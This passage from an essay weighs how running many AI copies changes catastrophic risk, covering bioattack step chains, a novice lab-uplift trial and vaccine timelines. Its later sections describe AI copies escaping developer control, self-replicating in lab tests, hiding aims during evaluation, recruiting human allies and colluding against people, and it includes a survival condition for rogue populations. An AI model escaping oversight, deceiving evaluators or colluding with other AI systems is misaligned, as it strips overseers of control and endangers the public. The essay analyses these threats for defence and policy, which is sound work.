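*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect in models that made many attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over all the problems fell much more slowly, because the models had almost no chance of solving some of them on any given attempt. If the models had a 50% chance of solving each problem per attempt, nine attempts would leave 0.2% of the problems unsolved. If the chances were spread evenly between 0% and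 100%, nine attempts would leave 10% unsolved, and it would take 99 attempts to get down to 1%.

Even models from different companies make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At 0.77, averaging the forecasts of any number of models is no better than averaging those of 1.3 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were most similar among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Forecasting is very different from dealing with attacks, but copies of a single model should make even more similar mistakes than these models did.

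This makes 63% far too high for 10,000 copies that follow one approach, but even a 1% chance of millions of deaths is an enormous danger, and each new model or idea may bring a separate chance. Twenty approaches with an independent 1% chance each would have about an 18% chance of at least one success. Similar errors also hurt defenders, because if copies of one model guard every laboratory and power station, an attack that gets past one copy will probably get past the others.

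### What AI copies cannot do by themselves

An engineered disease is the usual example of a single attack that could kill millions. AI copies could write 10,000 plans for such an attack, but N in the formula counts only the attempts that somebody carries out. Carrying one out requires materials, equipment, time and hands-on skill. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* explains that the same knowledge can be dangerous if a hostile state has it but harmless if a terrorist has it and can't act on it.

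Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, compares laboratory work to a trade that people learn almost by apprenticeship. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, he says that having the recipe for a soufflé doesn't mean you can bake one.

Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) models a biological attack as a chain of steps, all of which must succeed. More powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each step, but there are far fewer of them. Sandberg and Nelson found that any attack that occurred would probably come from a powerful actor, but that weak actors quickly become the more likely source when there are fewer steps.

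An invented example shows why. Suppose there are ten powerful groups that succeed at each step 90% of the time, and 100,000 weak actors who succeed 10% of the time. If all of them tried once, the expected number of successes would be:

| Number of steps | Powerful groups | Weak actors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.3 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 10 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 100 |

If AI did three of the eight steps perfectly for everyone, the weak actors' expected successes would rise a thousandfold, from 0.001 to 1, while the powerful groups' would rise by only about a third. But Sandberg and Nelson also found that the hardest step limits what an actor can do. If only one weak actor in a million could manage one of the five remaining steps, their expected successes would fall to 0.00001, even with AI doing the other three steps perfectly.

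The real danger is smaller than in either set of numbers, since almost nobody wants to cause a catastrophe. But the example still shows that defenders can get the most from their effort by putting obstacles in the way of weak actors. A new obstacle that weak actors overcome 10% of the time removes 90% of the risk from them, but it removes only 10% of the risk from a group that overcomes it 90% of the time.

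### Does AI make novices better in the laboratory?

The largest public trial found little benefit from the models of mid-2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Half could use leading AI models and the Internet, and the rest had only the Internet. Both groups received safety training but no instruction in the procedures.

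Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The groups were too small to rule out that AI makes success more than twice as likely. People with AI got further on average. They did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of them learned to keep cells growing, compared with 55% of the others. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

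Novices gained much more on work they could do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Hands-on skill may explain the difference between the two studies.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined participants' conversations with the models in the 2025 trial and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice. This suggests that hands-on skill was not the only barrier. The models of 2026 give more accurate advice, so the trial's main result is weak evidence about how much novices would gain from using them now.

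### Defenses that factories have to make

A software company can copy a patch to a billion machines for almost nothing, but a vaccine needs human trials, factories, refrigerated transport and somebody to give each injection. Researchers designed one of the first COVID-19 vaccines within two days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorize it until December. Design took less than 1% of that time, so a million AI copies designing it instantly would have saved at most two days. AI might also help plan trials or run factories, but the people in a trial would still need time to develop immunity and encounter the disease.

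According to *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026), a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it with experiments. The need for experiments therefore slows both attackers and defenders, but an attacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders may have to protect billions of people one at a time.

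Defenders can copy some defenses more easily than others. Software that checks orders for synthetic DNA and warns suppliers about dangerous ones can serve every supplier. Equipment that detects an outbreak early is harder to copy because somebody has to build, install and maintain it. Both have to be in place before an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes efforts to prepare society for such risks as "uneven and largely untested".

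### When the attackers are AI copies

So far the attackers have been people who use AI. If AI systems themselves turned against people, the defenders might no longer be the larger side. Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) calculates how many copies a developer could run with the computing power that trained a human-level model. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ calculations and that a copy would need 10¹⁴ per second:

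10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year. This number is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would still be enough to run 30 million.

Karnofsky assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects that by about 2027 the hardware used to train a model will be able to run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Even one million copies would do the work of 10 to 100 million people, though physical experiments could slow them down. He compares the copies to a country of geniuses, and Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that such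 a country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to.

Both are estimates of how many copies could exist, not of how likely they are to attack. Karnofsky deliberately set aside the question of why AI systems would turn against people. He argued that they would not need superhuman intelligence to win, because they could have human-level skills and outnumber people.

### Could a population of copies survive on its own?

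*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), drawing on a 2024 analysis by METR, an organization that tests AI models, lists what copies would have to do to keep running outside their developer's control: earn money, acquire computing power, install and maintain copies of themselves, and adapt when people tried to stop them. It put the threshold for doing this at tasks that take a person weeks. GPT-5, released in August 2025, could complete tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes half the time.

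The gap has narrowed a lot since then. In November 2026 METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites a doubling time of roughly four months for this measure. At that pace, models would reach two working weeks, or 80 hours, in about half a year. GPT-5's result is therefore no longer very reassuring, although a model that can finish a long task half the time would not necessarily survive while people hunt for it.

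Laboratory tests have also shown AI systems copying themselves. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, models broke into test computers and set up working copies there. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), researchers released an AI-driven worm from one machine into an isolated network of different kinds of computers. The worm's model could run on a single graphics processor, so it did not need a data center. Individual copies often failed, but others kept trying the difficult machines until an attack worked. This illustrates the repeated-attempts calculation, although the researchers had chosen machines with exploitable flaws.

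Whether such a population lasts depends on how fast defenders remove it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) gives the condition for survival as

λ_spawn > λ_takedown,

where λ_spawn is the rate at which copies start new ones and λ_takedown is the rate at which people shut them down. Suppose each copy starts a new one every ten days on average. If defenders take 20 days on average to find and remove a copy, the population grows by about 5% a day and doubles every two weeks. If they take five days, it shrinks by about 10% a day and halves every week. A small, quick team that can close accounts at the largest hosting companies may therefore do more than millions of people who don't know the copies are there.

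Money is another constraint. At the earlier estimate of $46 a day per copy, the revenue from the Storm botnet's spam could have paid for only about 150 copies. Copies could steal computing power instead, but stealing more would give more owners a reason to look for them.

Karnofsky doesn't think people could rely on switching the copies off. He suggests that the copies might recruit human allies to rent servers for them, or stay on a company's own servers and pretend to work normally. He also worries that people will eventually give AI systems control of robots and weapons. Each would weaken a different limit, but a large population of copies would have to hide from many accomplices or owners, and one mistake could expose it.

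### Can defenders trust their own copies?

Defenders can also run AI copies, probably many more than attackers can, since they have far more computing power. If 1% of a million copies turned against their owners and the rest kept working for them, defenders would have a 99 to 1 advantage. But if the cause was the model's training, all one million might turn, leaving defenders who had relied on them with none.

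Karnofsky argues that the balance of power some people expect between companies and governments with their own AI systems wouldn't help if those systems cooperated with each other against people. Using models from several developers should reduce this risk, but perhaps by less than one would hope. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so a model that checks another's work may miss the same problems. This isn't evidence that the models share goals, however, since two models can make the same mistake about a forecast without being inclined to help each other.

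### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that society should plan around an AI takeover. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they discuss catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes with disastrous results. They call this risk speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They expect organizations to give AI systems important powers only after the systems prove reliable in less important work.

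A system hiding its aims could pass those tests, which is the behavior Karnofsky worries about. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem and point out that AI also helps detect it. Developers can examine a model's internals as well as its behavior, though Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that how much this helps depends on how much people invest in the techniques.

They mainly recommend resilience, which means preparing so that shocks are less likely to do harm and society can recover when they do. They think the main defenses should be where attackers have to act. An AI model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, but the recipient's email provider can check the sender and the links. Likewise, a supplier can refuse a dangerous order whether the customer got the idea from a book, an AI model or a colleague.

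Others would rather restrict access to dangerous AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends tracking AI chips and keeping the most dangerous models from terrorists and similar groups. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. They also warn that if everyone depended on a few approved models, one flaw could affect everyone, much as worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they estimate that restrictions can delay the spread of capabilities by a few months at most. A few months can be enough to fix many software flaws, as Mozilla did with hundreds in Firefox, but the first COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year.

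Terrorists who don't fear retaliation pose a particular problem for resilience. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that once they have advanced AI, society has to defend against every weapon the AI helps them build. If there were five such weapons and each defense had an independent 95% chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be about 77%.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best historical evidence comes from computer security, where society survived worms by improving software instead of restricting the Internet. They admit the transition was painful, and that teenagers brought down major websites before defenses improved. But much of that improvement came after attacks showed people what to fix. Defenders could learn from Code Red and Slammer because the Internet survived them, and they might not be able to do the same after an engineered pandemic. Resilience can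 still help if it keeps the first attack small enough to recover from, but governments have to pay for it before the attack happens. Narayanan and Kapoor say governments have so far done too little of this.

Some measures make sense on either view. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends monitoring the equipment used for bioengineering, because a hostile AI system would need it as much as a terrorist would. Neither could make up for missing equipment by running more copies of an AI, but both would look for the one supplier that didn't check its buyers.
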